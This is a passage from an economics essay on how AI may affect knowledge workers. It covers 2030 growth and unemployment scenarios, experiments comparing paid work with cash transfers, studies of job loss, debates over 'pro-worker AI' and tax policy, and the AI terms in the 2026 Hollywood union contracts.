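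About 24% said AI could already build and maintain a working software product, and 52% expected it to run a small online business with no employees by 2030. On the hardest task, a Nobel-level discovery, 39% expected AI to succeed by 2030 and 40% said it never would.

The typical respondent expected AI to be able to do six of the eight tasks by 2030, but thought people would use it for only 40% of what it could do, and that about half of this use would be automation. When the economists put each person's answers into the model, the median result was close to the substantial scenario, with output 8.6% higher than without AI and unemployment at 4.6%. Respondents did not forecast those outcomes themselves. The figures come from the 3,259 people who answered all five questions. The answers of the middle half of respondents implied output gains of between 3% and 19%, and Anthropic puts about 10%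 of respondents near the extreme scenario.

Judging by their answers about the eight tasks, knowledge workers typically expected AI to be able to do 71% of knowledge work by 2030, but when asked about their own working hours, they said 27%. If the 27% figure is right, AI could affect about 17% of the economy's tasks in 2030, less than in the modest scenario. People may underestimate how replaceable they are, or they may know about parts of their work that a short list of tasks leaves out.

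### Which path the economy is on

The three scenarios start from the same point in mid-2026 and differ little before the end of 2027. The share of the economy's work for which people use AI would have to grow by about 35% a year to reach its 2030 level in the modest scenario, 85% in the substantial one and 140% in the extreme one.

AI's abilities have been improving quickly enough for the fastest scenario. For example, the best agent's success rate on the Remote Labor Index has risen steeply in about a year, though that test does not measure the same thing as the model's first assumption. Adoption looks slower. Nolan reports that 56.1% of firms in data from the payments company Ramp paid for AI in August 2026, up only 0.4 percentage points from July. Ramp's economist, Ara Kharazian, told Nolan that, apart from coding agents, AI companies had not yet built a product that makes most office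 workers much more productive.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, expects this combination of fast progress and slow adoption to continue. In the model, if AI could affect 50% of the economy's tasks, as in the extreme scenario, but people used it for only 20% of that work, as in the modest one, AI would do or help with about 10% of all work, close to the substantial scenario's 12%.

The modest scenario may already be too low. It assumes people will use AI for 4% of the economy's work in 2030, saving about 1% of hours. Workers in the surveys that Meng and Chen used already report more than that on both measures. They may overestimate their savings, and an hour with a chatbot open isn't necessarily an hour of work that AI does. Still, some reviewers also worried that the scenario was too low.

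Many economists are equally sceptical of the extreme scenario. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) call growth above 10% a year extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They suggest 4% to 5% as a more reasonable baseline, slightly below growth in the final year of the substantial scenario. Nolan lists five things that Moll thinks would all have to happen for growth to explode. Automation would have to spread faster than it ever has, people would have to keep spending on whatever AI makes cheap, demand would have to keep up with all the new output, AI would have to improve itself through automated research, and there would have to be no major cyber incident that destroyed trust.

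The extreme scenario assumes that within four years people will use AI for 60% of the work it can affect, which meets the first condition. It avoids the third condition by leaving out weak demand. The scenario is therefore better evidence of how such growth would affect knowledge workers than of whether that growth will happen.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* gives the probabilities that the model lacks. Economists put a 47% chance on moderate AI progress by 2030 and 14% on rapid progress. Wladawsky-Berger (2026) reports that rapid progress meant AI that surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, and that even then economists expected only 3.3% growth and 6% unemployment in 2030. They seem to disagree with the extreme scenario more about how fast AI's abilities will change the economy than about what those abilities will be.

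Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) describes a bet on whether US output per person will grow by at least 15% within a single year by the end of 2033. The side betting on fast growth put up $60,000 against $240,000 from Moll and the investor Andrew Ho, so it breaks even on average if its chance of winning is about one in five. In the extreme scenario, that side would narrowly win by 2030.

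Korinek told Axios that the next year or two will show how fast AI's abilities improve, how quickly they spread and how much they raise productivity. The data could still be hard to interpret because statisticians define the measures in different ways. The model starts from a labour share of 60%, for example, while Axios reports a record low of 53% for the second quarter of 2026. The lower figure does not mean that the economy is already halfway to the extreme scenario. The change in a single measure over time would be better evidence.

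## Whether income can replace a career: evidence from experiments and job loss

Even if a government replaced all the pay that knowledge workers lost, many would still be without their work. To test whether money can make up for lost work, researchers have given some people jobs and others cash, and have followed people who lost or left their work.

Whether income can replace a career depends on what people need. They may need only a secure income, or they may also need a regular occupation, perhaps of almost any kind. Or they may need the particular profession they chose and trained for. A public fund could provide an income, and a guaranteed job as a gardener could provide an occupation, but neither would give an architect back their profession.

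The best-known study of life without work was done in Marienthal, an Austrian village whose factory closed at the start of the Great Depression. By 1932, Susskind notes, three-quarters of its families had nobody in work. The social psychologist Marie Jahoda and her colleagues found that people borrowed fewer library books, dropped out of political parties and walked more slowly. One woman told them that the day she got back to the factory would be the happiest of her life, and "not only for the money".

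Jahoda later argued that people need to structure their time, meet others, share in a common effort, have a recognised place in society and stay active. But the villagers lost their wages and their work at the same time, and the study had no comparison group, so it can't show which loss harmed them.

### The same money, with and without work

Experiments can separate the effects of work from those of income by paying some people to work and giving others the same money without requiring work. *The Psychosocial Value of Employment* (Hussam, Kelley and colleagues, 2022) reports such an experiment with 745 Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh, where the law bars refugees from formal jobs.

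The researchers randomly assigned 149 blocks of the camps to three groups. In 33 blocks, participants received 50 taka (about $0.60) a week for answering a short survey. In another 33, participants received 450 taka (about $5.30) a week for the same survey, probably enough to double what they could consume. In the remaining 83, participants earned an average of 450 taka a week by working about three days. Four times each working day, they recorded what 15 of their neighbours were doing, which took about two and a half hours in all.

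After eight weeks, the researchers compared the groups on an index of depression, stress, life satisfaction, self-worth, sociability, and sense of control and stability. Work raised the index by 0.21 units. Cash alone raised it by 0.06, which could be due to chance. People with work were 10 percentage points less likely to be depressed than the control group. They also did better on memory and arithmetic tests, where it is harder to change one's score to please the researchers.

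The workers seemed to know that the job was good for them. After the eight weeks, the researchers offered them one more week of work, possibly without pay. More than half preferred an unpaid week of work to receiving 200 taka (about $2.50) for a brief survey, and nearly everyone who wanted the extra work then did it.

People who were employed in name still felt worse the longer it had been since their last working day. The clearest explanation in the study was people's standing in their families. Compared with the control group, men with work ranked themselves higher within the family, while men who received only cash ranked themselves lower. Women ranked themselves higher in both cases. Part of the benefit of work therefore seems to come from a community's expectation that men should earn a living. That expectation could weaken in a society where few people had jobs.

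The refugees' lives differed greatly from those of most professionals. At the start, 78% of them were depressed, only 11% had worked in the previous month, and they spent about eight hours a day on activities such as napping or sitting idle. Someone with savings, a library and the freedom to travel has more ways to fill a day. The researchers warn against applying the results to other settings.

Still, a few hours of counting neighbours improved these people's lives, even though none of them had trained for the job or aspired to it. This is good evidence that work can matter apart from its pay, but it also suggests that the work need not be a career.

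### A guaranteed job in Marienthal

Ninety years after Jahoda's study, Austria's public employment service guaranteed a job to everyone in the municipality that includes Marienthal who had been unemployed for at least nine months. The guarantee ran from October 2020 to March 2024. Kasy and Lehner (2025), who helped design the programme, evaluated it in *Employing the unemployed of Marienthal*. They sorted the first 62 participants into similar pairs and randomly chose one person from each pair to start four months before the other. In February 2021, when only the early group had started work, they surveyed both groups.

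After about eight weeks of preparation, participants took subsidised jobs with ordinary employers or joined a new social enterprise that did carpentry, gardening, renovation and similar work. They earned at least the minimum wage for their occupation, around €1,500 a month. Participants faced no penalty for refusing a job, but everyone who was offered one accepted.

The survey asked about Jahoda's five benefits of work and about money, and Kasy and Lehner put the answers on a scale from 0 to 1:

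| Benefit | Early group | Late group | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enough money | 0.64 | 0.44 | 0.20 |
| Recognition | 0.75 | 0.62 | 0.14 |
| Activity | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.11 |
| Social contact | 0.65 | 0.57 | 0.09 |
| Shared purpose | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.06 |
| Structured days | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.05 |
| Average of all six | 0.68 | 0.57 | 0.11 |

Money accounts for nearly a third of the gain in the average. The early group's income averaged €1,280 a month, compared with €888 in the late group. Only 43 people answered, so the differences in social contact, shared purpose and structured days could be due to chance. The questions about recognition ask whether friends value a person's company, so they are a poor measure of the respect that professionals get from colleagues and clients.

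General well-being also improved, but anxiety and depression did not change significantly. These comparisons probably understate the effect of having a job, because the early group had been employed for only about half the time since the programme began. A year later, participants were still doing better than long-term unemployed people in similar towns, though only about a third of the people Kasy and Lehner approached there answered the survey.

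Kasy and Lehner doubt that an extra €390 a month explains such large effects, since studies of cash payments in rich countries have often found little improvement in well-being. But nobody in the trial received the money without the job, so unlike the refugee experiment, the trial can't separate the effect of income from the effect of work.

Until the end of 2022, the programme cost about €388 a month more per participant than the usual benefits and services, almost exactly what participants gained in income. Giving them that amount in cash would have cost about as much, so any other benefits of the jobs came at almost no extra cost. The comparison would be much less favourable for professionals, because guaranteeing an accountant a job at their old salary would cost far more.

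One participant, aged 60 and with several university degrees, had sent more than 600 job applications in three years. The programme gave him work documenting Marienthal's history with the local museum, which he called extremely valuable. His case is encouraging for other displaced professionals, and the organisers tried to match jobs to people's experience and interests, but a town needs few archivists. Of the 39 jobs the programme had created outside the ordinary labour market by November 2022, 13 were for carpenters, seven for tailors and six for gardeners.

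### A thousand dollars a month

*The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) reports on a trial in Texas and Illinois by the research organisation OpenResearch. In the trial, 1,000 people received $1,000 a month for three years, 2,000 others received $50 a month, and all were free to work as much as they liked. Participants were between 21 and 40, and their household income averaged about $29,900 before the trial, so the larger payment raised it by 40%.

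Recipients worked one to two hours a week less than the control group and were 4.1 percentage points less likely to be in the labour market. They earned about $1,800 a year less, but with the payments they were still roughly $9,600 a year better off. They reported greater well-being in the first year, but the gain was no longer significant in the second year and had disappeared by the third. Improvements in stress, mental health and food security faded in the same way.

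People may have become used to the money, as Vivalt and colleagues suggest. They also knew the payments would end, which may have worried them more as the date approached.

Recipients took about 0.8 months longer between jobs, on top of an average of 7.8, but their jobs were no better on an index of 35 measures covering wages, training, stability and daily working life. This goes against the hope of some basic income supporters that the money will let people hold out for better work. Recipients seemed more likely to insist on interesting or meaningful work, but with so many comparisons this could easily be chance.

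Recipients mostly used the extra time for leisure, and the researchers could rule out even small increases in time spent on exercise, childcare or self-improvement. But the extra time was only an hour or two a week, which is too little for a fair test of Danaher's view that people would find the goods of work in their free time. A companion paper, *The Causal Effects of Income on Political Attitudes and Behavior*, found some evidence that recipients came to see work as more important for individuals and for society.

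The effects also reached others in the household. Rhodes, Broockman and colleagues (2026) found in *Income Shocks and Intrahousehold Dynamics* that recipients' partners were less likely to get a promotion or move to a better job, while other household members were more likely to take up education or training.

Smaller trials don't consistently show that people work less. The American Enterprise Institute's *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots* (2026) reviewed 30 randomised trials in the United States and found that payments raised the share of people in work by 0.8 percentage points on average. Only four of those trials paid 500 or more people, and a small trial can easily miss an effect of a few percentage points.

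These results are better evidence about topping up a low income than about replacing a career. A payment of $12,000 a year is far below a professional salary, and most recipients who had jobs kept them. The results by education are more relevant. Recipients with a bachelor's degree reduced their work less than those without one, perhaps because their jobs offered more than pay. But the researchers treat this comparison as exploratory, and younger recipients without degrees may have worked less because they were studying.

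OpenResearch kept collecting data until March 2026, more than two years after the payments stopped. Bartik, Broockman and colleagues, in *Design for "The causal effects of sustained unconditional cash transfers"*, explain how they will use the data to check whether the effects lasted.

### Losing a long-held job

*Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers* (1993), a study of mass layoffs by the economists Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan, used Pennsylvania records from the 1970s and 1980s to track workers who had spent at least six years at the same firm. Those who left firms in serious decline earned about 25% less per year, even several years later, than they would otherwise have earned. The losses were substantial even for people who found new jobs at similar firms, probably because some of their skills were worth most to their old employer.

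Losing a job reduces later earnings more when unemployment is high. Davis and von Wachter (2011), in *Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss*, studied the Social Security records of American men who had worked for at least three years at a larger firm. Over the 20 years after a mass layoff, men who lost their jobs lost the equivalent of 1.4 years of their previous earnings if national unemployment was below 6% at the time of the layoff, and 2.8 years if it was above 8%.

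For someone who earned $120,000, the present value of the loss is $168,000 in good times and $336,000 in bad ones. A few months of severance pay would cover little of either amount. The larger figure is more relevant to the extreme scenario, where unemployment is well above 8%. Even that figure might be too low, because jobs usually return after a recession, but jobs that AI has taken over might not.

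Job loss also seems to shorten lives. *Job Displacement and Mortality* (Sullivan and von Wachter, 2009) matched the Pennsylvania records to death records. Among men with long service, the death rate in the year after losing a job was 50% to 100% higher than expected. Twenty years later, it was still 10% to 15% higher. If that increase lasted for life, a man who lost his job at 40 would lose 1 to 1.5 years of life expectancy.

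Men whose earnings fell more also had larger increases in mortality, which suggests that lost income caused part of the harm. This supports the view that the distribution of wealth is the main problem. But nobody replaced these men's lost pay, so the study can't show how much of the harm compensation would have prevented. Many of them came from declining heavy industries, and American workers often lose their health insurance with their job, so the figures may not apply to a displaced designer in Vienna.

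### Lottery winners and retirees

Lottery winners can show how people fare when they need a salary less. In *Long-Run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-Being* (2020), Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini surveyed Swedish lottery players 5 to 22 years after a draw. Winners of large prizes were still more satisfied with their lives than comparable players, but the effects on happiness and mental health were smaller.

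The contrast with the American trial suggests that lasting wealth does more for people than temporary payments, which is one argument for giving people shares rather than short-term cash. Lottery players may not be typical, though, since they tend to be more willing to take risks.

According to Vivalt and colleagues, lottery studies find that people with higher incomes cut back their work more after a win. Many professionals might therefore welcome a chance to work less. But a lawyer who wins the lottery can take fewer cases or keep only the interesting ones, a choice that a lawyer whose clients have all switched to AI doesn't have, even with the same amount of money.

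Hetschko, Knabe and Schöb (2014), in *Changing Identity*, used a long-running survey of German households to see how life satisfaction changed at retirement. It hardly changed for people who retired from a job, but it rose substantially for unemployed people, although they had no job before or after. The economists' explanation is that retirement freed the unemployed from the expectation that working-age adults should have a job.

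This is some of the best evidence that people can give up a career without becoming less satisfied, if they have a pension and leave at the usual age. It also suggests that much of the unhappiness of unemployment comes from breaking a social norm.

### When a whole profession shrinks

Most of these studies look at people who were out of work while others around them had jobs. If AI put much of a profession out of work at once, the stigma would probably be weaker, because people would have less reason to feel like failures. In *Unemployment as a Social Norm* (2003), Andrew Clark found that unemployed people in Britain, especially men, felt better when more people in their region were also unemployed, or when their partner was.

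But less stigma may not be enough. Few people in the Rohingya camps had jobs, so being out of work was normal, yet work still helped people far more than cash did. In Marienthal in the 1930s, people became apathetic even though most of their neighbours were also out of work. Poverty probably explains part of that.

Both places were poor and gave people little else to do, and in the camps, at least, the community still expected men to provide for their families. A rich society might in time stop centring life on work, as Susskind suggests. The camp results are therefore a better guide to the first years of mass displacement, when people would still hold the old expectations, than to later ones.

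Finding another job would also be harder. The Pennsylvania workers lost a quarter of their earnings even though many could look for similar work elsewhere. If AI did most accounting everywhere, displaced accountants would lose the value of their training as well as their jobs, and they would compete with one another for whatever jobs remained.

None of these studies directly tests whether people need their own profession. The refugees had no careers to lose, and fewer than half had any formal education. In Marienthal, long-term unemployed people, some of whom had given up hope of finding work, benefited from new occupations such as carpentry. That doesn't show that a newly displaced radiologist would benefit too. Scripter would expect many such people to see the new work as worthwhile in principle but not as their own.

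A direct test would continue the salaries of professionals who had just lost their jobs to AI, and randomly offer some a job in their old field, some a job in a new field, and the rest no job. The group with no offer would show how far income alone can replace a career, and the difference between the other two groups would show how much the profession itself matters.

The job in the old field would be the hardest to provide. The trial could give an accountant an office, colleagues and familiar problems again, but the accountant's work would contribute nothing if AI had already done the books correctly.

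## Whether policy can steer AI towards work that uses human skill

Once AI does the books correctly, a government can do little to make an accountant's work useful again. Some economists therefore want governments to act earlier, by influencing which AI tools companies build and buy. The most detailed proposal is in the February 2026 paper *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence* by Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson, who call a technology pro-worker if it makes human skill more valuable by widening what workers can do.

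### Five kinds of technology

Few inventions meet that definition. The economists divide new technologies into five kinds, mostly with examples from an electrician's work:

| Kind of technology | Example | Value of expertise | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes workers faster at the same tasks | Electric cable stripper replaces a hand tool | Could rise or fall | About the same |
| Makes an existing machine better | Lighter, faster cable stripper | Could rise or fall | About the same |
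| Automates tasks | Robot that installs cable | Falls | Falls |
| Creates new tasks | Fibre optics, occupancy sensors | Rises | Rises |
| Levels expertise | Fingertip oxygen meter that a medical technician can use without a blood test | Rises for newcomers, may fall for experts | Could rise or fall |

Tools that speed up work don't guarantee higher pay, because prices can fall. If a better cable stripper lets electricians install 20% more cable an hour and competition cuts the price of installation by 25%, they earn 10% less an hour. A cable-laying robot is worse for them, because their skill in laying cable will be worth little in their next job. Other tools let less trained people do work that used to need an expert, so the newcomers gain and the expert may lose.

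New tasks avoid this conflict. When buildings began to need fibre-optic networks, people had to learn how to plan and maintain them, and there were no established experts to undercut. Acemoglu and colleagues therefore consider technology that creates new tasks the only kind that is unambiguously good for workers. They think AI companies put too much effort into automation, though they don't object to automation itself, since it makes products cheaper.

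### Three tools for an aircraft mechanic

The United States had 161,000 aircraft mechanics in 2024, with median pay of $79,000. Mechanics need federal certification to work unsupervised. The economists imagine three AI tools for aircraft repair. One, described earlier, guides an untrained person through a repair, which removes the reason to pay for certified skill.

Another, the AMT Assistant, is for trained mechanics. They upload photographs and test data, and it suggests further tests, fills in the paperwork and generates practice cases that work much like a flight simulator. Mechanics can then handle rare faults that they couldn't before. But beginners also learn faster and can compete sooner with experienced colleagues, so the economists call the tool close to pro-worker but not fully so.

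The last tool, AMT Liftoff, teaches aircraft mechanics to maintain spacecraft. Demand for that work is growing and hardly anyone does it yet, so no existing workers lose out. Acemoglu and colleagues concede that such cases are rare.

Some real tools resemble the Assistant. The electrical company Schneider Electric has one that drafts maintenance recommendations, which has reportedly halved the time engineers spend on reports. At the US patent office, almost 80% of examiners had tried AI search by June 2024. A Chinese delivery platform gave couriers with hearing impairments a chatbot that handles their phone calls, and their customer reviews caught up with those of other couriers. These cases show that AI can make people better at their jobs, but none shows that pay rose. The economists have no wage data for the Schneider tool, and they accept that the patent tool might simply save labour.

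Similar software can also serve opposite purposes. An AI assistant for cleaners in the Pacific Northwest gives them instructions and checks the results, and Acemoglu and colleagues consider it potentially pro-worker. They don't consider Amazon's Flex app, which directs and monitors delivery drivers, to be pro-worker, although they guess that it uses much the same technology. They can't say whether employers will eventually use the cleaners' assistant the way Amazon uses Flex, so a government that subsidised such an assistant might end up paying for surveillance.

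### Why companies might choose the wrong tools

Companies may need encouragement to adopt pro-worker tools, even if the tools raise output. The most precise reason economists give is that some employees earn more than their next-best job would pay, a difference called a rent.

Suppose an insurer pays a claims specialist $50 an hour. The specialist's next-best job would pay $30 an hour, which is also the value of the work they would do there. AI can handle the claims for $40 an hour. The insurer saves $10 an hour by switching to AI, but the economy uses $40 of computing and other resources to free labour worth $30, so total output falls by $10. The specialist loses $20 an hour, of which $10 goes to shareholders and the other $10 is the lost output. If the specialist had earned $30 an hour, the insurer would have kept them until AI cost less than $30.

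Acemoglu and colleagues cite 2026 research by Acemoglu and Restrepo, which found that firms aim automation at high-rent tasks and that this lowers workers' earnings. This is a particular risk for professionals at very profitable firms, who are especially likely to earn rents.

The economists also suspect that managers in conflict with a union buy automation to weaken the union. AI developers have built their businesses on selling automation software, and start-ups tend to make what the large companies will buy. Many AI researchers see AGI as their field's highest goal. Acemoglu has called that ambition "the enemy of pro-worker AI", according to MIT Sloan.

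The evidence that the market neglects pro-worker AI is thin. Acemoglu and colleagues say that no authoritative estimates exist, and they rely on anecdotes. They also acknowledge that such tools might be less feasible or less profitable than they think. In the Brookings Institution version of their paper, they write that market failures "lead to" underinvestment, but in the working paper's abstract they write only that these failures "may lead" to it.

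Their case also depends on AI being better at helping experts than at replacing them. They reason that a tool that works alone must be nearly flawless, but one that helps an expert only has to be useful. In June 2026 Acemoglu told Fortune (2026) that AI was "just not great for hard tasks yet". But AI agents' rapid gains on the Remote Labor Index suggest that the range of work in which AI can only help is shrinking. The economists answer that it would be foolish to treat AGI as certain, and that society should also invest for futures without it. That is reasonable, especially for tools that bring benefits within a few years.

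### When more people can do the work

The economist Joshua Gans, who co-wrote the O-ring paper described earlier, argues that the definition of pro-worker AI contains a contradiction. Acemoglu and colleagues say expertise is expensive partly because few people have it, so a tool that widens what workers can do may also lower the price of their skill. The few people who could once read and write had a large advantage, which shrank when schools taught everyone, but Gans doesn't recall anyone calling universal education bad for workers.

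An AI tool that lets less specialised workers do expert work can raise or lower workers' total earnings. In a hypothetical market, tax advisers charge $200 an hour and sell 100 hours a week. An AI tool then lets bookkeepers who earned $40 an hour give the same advice, and competition pushes the price down to $100. If clients now buy 150 hours, tax advice earns workers $15,000 a week instead of $20,000. If they buy 250 hours, it earns workers $25,000. In both cases, the original advisers' hourly pay halves, the bookkeepers' more than doubles and clients pay half as much per hour.

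Acemoglu and colleagues would call this tool ambiguous, so Gans's objection weakens their label more than their analysis. A tool can fail to qualify as "pro-worker" and still help many badly paid people at the expense of a few well-paid ones, which matters because the label sounds like a test for what governments should support. Ride-hailing apps are an example. The United States had about 289,000 taxi drivers and chauffeurs in 2000 and 780,000 in 2018, while their average earnings fell from 67% to 55% of the national average. Acemoglu and colleagues don't count these apps as pro-worker, though they point out that the new drivers evidently preferred the work to their other options.

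Gans also thinks economists should first identify what the market prices wrongly, as it does with pollution, and calls the paper's nine policy proposals a "laundry list" with no clear link to such an error. The theory of rents partly addresses this objection because it identifies a wrong price. In the example, the insurer responds to a $50 wage when the specialist's time is worth $30 elsewhere. But most of the nine proposals, such as building AI expertise in government, would not correct that price.

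The American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank that favours free markets, doubts that governments can steer technology towards particular jobs. AEI's *The Mirage of “Pro-Worker AI” via Public Policy* (2026) uses cash machines as one example. The machines made bank branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more branches and moved tellers into customer service. A planner who had tried to protect tellers from cash machines might have prevented this. AEI would limit the government's role to training, competition policy and a safety net.

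Acemoglu and colleagues had answered some of this at an event a few days before AEI's post. According to The Hamilton Project's *Event recap—AI + work* (2026), Johnson rejected the idea that nobody can or should change the direction of technology, and called the present direction avoidable. Acemoglu accepted that government could not do it alone and said that AI researchers would have to change their priorities. Autor spoke only of steering "modestly".

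Public money can change what organisations buy. In 2009 the US government began to reward hospitals for adopting electronic health records and to penalise those that did not. Within a decade, the share of hospitals using them rose from about 10% to nearly all. But it is much harder to predict which purchases will raise the value of a nurse's skill.

### Taxing labour and software alike

One proposal is to remove any bias in the tax system that favours machines over people. Each company would then choose for itself, and officials would not need to predict anything.

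Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo (2020), in *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?*, argue that US taxes favour automation over workers. A Brookings summary with the same title, from March 2020, gives an effective tax rate of more than 28.5% on labour and about 5% on equipment and software. The three economists calculated that the ideal rates would be 9% on labour and 22% on equipment and software. Sara Brown reports that a later brief by the same economists puts the current rate on labour at 25%.

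Suppose an employee would do an hour's work for $30 after tax, and a machine's owner would supply the same work for $35 after tax. The employee is the cheaper choice for society. But if wages are taxed at 25% and payments to the machine's owner at 5%, the company has to pay $40 for the employee and about $37 for the machine, so it automates. If both were taxed at 15%, the employee would cost about $35 and the machine about $41, so the company would choose the employee.

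The predicted gains are moderate. In the paper's April 2020 version, modest tax reforms raise employment by 1.14% to 1.96%, less than the 1.9% to 2.9% in the March draft. At today's employment, the April figures would mean roughly 2 to 3 million more US jobs.

Adam Michel of the Cato Institute, in *The AI Panic Is Producing Terrible Tax Ideas*, denies that the gap exists. Companies can already deduct wages from their taxable profits immediately, so he considers letting them do the same with machines equal treatment, not a subsidy. He also argues that payroll taxes mostly reduce workers' take-home pay instead of raising companies' costs. If he is right, the employee in the example would accept $30 before tax and take home $22.50, and the tax would give the company no reason to automate. The two sides disagree mainly about who bears payroll taxes, and the answer probably differs by occupation.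 A specialist with few other options is more likely to accept lower pay because of a tax than someone who can easily find other work.

The figures also predate a 2025 tax law that lets companies immediately deduct the full cost of equipment, research and new factories. Michel thinks the law gives such spending the same tax treatment as labour. If Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo are right, it made automation more attractive. But many companies rent AI by subscription and can deduct the fee immediately, as they can a salary, so the rules on equipment matter more to data centre owners.

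The government could tax labor and equipment equally by cutting payroll taxes or by raising taxes on equipment, and the choice would affect who pays. A payroll tax cut would help workers but reduce government revenue. A higher equipment tax would fall first on the equipment's owners, but workers could bear some of the cost if companies invested less.

A tax on compute is less targeted. Michel notes that Johnson has called it "a sensible policy lever to consider" for slowing automation. But it would raise the cost of both the mechanics' Assistant and the tool that makes their training worthless. Jonathan Choi and Paul Connell extended an economic model of automation to test such policies. According to TaxProf Blog's *Choi & Connell* (2026), they found every fixed policy too fragile, because nobody knows whether AI will mostly replace workers or make them more productive.

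### Public money in hospitals and schools

Governments have the most influence in the sectors they fund. Acemoglu and colleagues point out that the United States spends about 18% of its GDP on health care and 6% on education. Government insurance programmes pay for 43% of health spending, and public money covers 92% of spending on schools. Both sectors employ many trained people who make decisions about individual patients and students.

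The economists suggest that the government set goals, buy tools that meet them, and hold competitions that award developers prizes for good results. They don't want it to build AI or dictate how people use it. Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, could also pay for care by nurse practitioners who use AI. Nurse practitioners and patients would gain, taxpayers would pay for tools that fail, and some doctors would lose work.

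There is little evidence so far on how such purchases would affect staff. One of the economists' examples is a tool that would read students' quizzes and suggest how a teacher could group them. It doesn't exist yet, but they are helping to develop it and plan to test it in India, Kenya and Nigeria. Gans, who works on AI teaching tools, likes the idea but points out that it might let more people teach well, which would make teachers' skill less scarce.

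Research grants are also small compared with projected AI spending. The federal government spent close to $3 billion a year on AI research from 2022 to 2024, which the economists consider enough to make a difference. But Michel cites an optimistic projection of $1.4 trillion in AI spending for 2027, nearly 500 times as much. Public grants could still matter for questions that companies neglect, such as why some combinations of people and AI perform worse than either alone.

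### Beginners, shorter hours and layoff notices

Beginners have the most urgent need for help, judging by the Copilot study and the payroll records.

The economic case for helping junior workers is also stronger than the case for most of the policies above. Juniors have traditionally covered part of the cost of their training by doing routine work. If AI does that work, a firm has to pay for the training itself, and a rival can then hire the person it trained. Each firm would rather recruit experienced people, but if they all do, few will be available in ten years. This is the kind of market failure that Gans asks for, though the argument holds only if firms still need senior staff by then.

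A subsidy for hiring beginners could help, but each extra job might cost the government more than the payment per hire. Suppose a company would hire six juniors a year without a subsidy, and a payment of $10,000 for each junior persuades it to hire eight. The government pays $80,000 for two extra jobs, or $40,000 each. It could pay only for hires above the sixth, which would cut the cost to $10,000 each, but it would have to know how many the company would have hired anyway. Klein Teeselink and Carey's results suggest that rules making it harder to dismiss people could backfire.

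The Carnegie Endowment recommends pilots of applied training and of wage insurance, which replaces part of the lost pay when someone has to take a lower-paid job. If a displaced designer's salary fell from $90,000 to $70,000, a scheme that covered half the loss would pay $10,000 a year, usually for a limited time. Taxpayers would fund the scheme, which would help people who find new work but not those who never got a first job. Equitable Growth's *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation*, from November 2026, argues that uncertainty about AI's effects is no excuse for waiting. Carnegie's call for pilots suggests there is little evidence on which schemes would work.

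Shorter hours, which Spencer proposes, would share out the remaining work. But if the consultants in the earlier example kept their weekly pay, their cost would rise from, say, $60 an hour to $100, and the firm would replace them with AI much sooner. If their weekly pay fell with their hours, they would earn less. When France cut its standard week from 40 hours to 39 in 1982, most workers kept their monthly pay, and the economists Bruno Crépon and Francis Kramarz found that people who had worked 40 hours became more likely to lose their jobs.

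Disclosure is much cheaper. Since 2025 New York has asked employers who give notice of a mass layoff whether automation was a cause. Honest answers could help workers and researchers, and companies would have only a little extra paperwork. But companies may not want to tell state officials that automation was a cause, and the notices, like other layoff counts, miss people whom firms never hired. The figures on hours of AI use that Meng and Chen want would probably be more informative.

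### What the Hollywood unions won

Workers can also negotiate limits on AI with their employers. In *Unbalanced labor market power is what makes technology—including AI—threatening to workers*, the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank with close ties to unions, calls stronger bargaining power the best "AI policy".

Rents, meaning pay above what workers could earn elsewhere, complicate this advice. A union that wins higher pay also gives the employer a stronger reason to automate, so it needs some control over automation as well. The Hollywood unions have tried to get both higher pay and control over automation, and in 2026 the three main ones signed four-year contracts with the studios.

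The Writers Guild of America kept the AI protections it won after its 2023 strike in its new contract. Studios can't make writers use AI, and they can't reduce a writer's credit and pay by treating AI-generated text as the source material for a script. Studios must now also tell the guild if they license scripts to train a commercial AI system. The guild can then ask to discuss the licence, including any payment to writers, but the contract doesn't guarantee payment.

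The actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, went further. The Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026) sets out its terms, including those on digital replicas, which are computer copies of real actors. If a studio uses a replica that an actor already owns, the actor now gets at least the standard day rate, plus residuals (payments for reuse) where a live performance would earn them. For films that start shooting from July 2027, studios need an actor's consent to dub them into another language with a replica. Studios also can't use a replica during a strike if they would need the actor's consent and the actor could refuse to work, so they can't keep filming with copies of those striking actors.

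Other terms cover "synthetics", AI-generated characters that look like real people but aren't copies of anyone identifiable. The studios say they don't intend to give a synthetic a human role unless it brings "significant additional value" to the film, and they must compare the synthetic with what a replica of a real actor could do. The union can take violations to arbitration, where damages may exceed what an actor would have earned.

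TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New Contract With Over 91% Approval* points out that nobody has defined "significant additional value". In TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA’s New AI Protections*, the union's chief negotiator, Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, argues that this is an advantage because studios will hesitate if they can't be sure an arbitrator will agree with them. That may hold until the first few rulings. If those favour the studios, the clause will protect much less than it seems to.

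The Directors Guild of America named security against AI as one of three priorities for the contract it signed in June 2026 (DGA 2026). HeySoCal's *Directors Guild members ratify 3-year agreement with producers* reports that the guild's 2023 contract already included terms that AI is not a person and can't take over members' duties.

These contracts benefit people who get hired, and studios pay for them, perhaps passing some of the cost on to audiences. They can require a human writer for a script but can't require a studio to make the film. The WGA says the industry has shrunk and has fewer jobs to offer, which is one reason its health fund needed rescuing. Since the contracts run until 2030, it is too early to know whether their AI terms will save any work.

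Other knowledge workers would find these limits hard to copy. The large studios bargain together, so none of them gains an advantage by refusing the terms, but an accountancy firm that agreed to similar limits alone could lose clients to competitors that had not. Few American accountants or software developers have a union, either.

### Rules that require a licensed human

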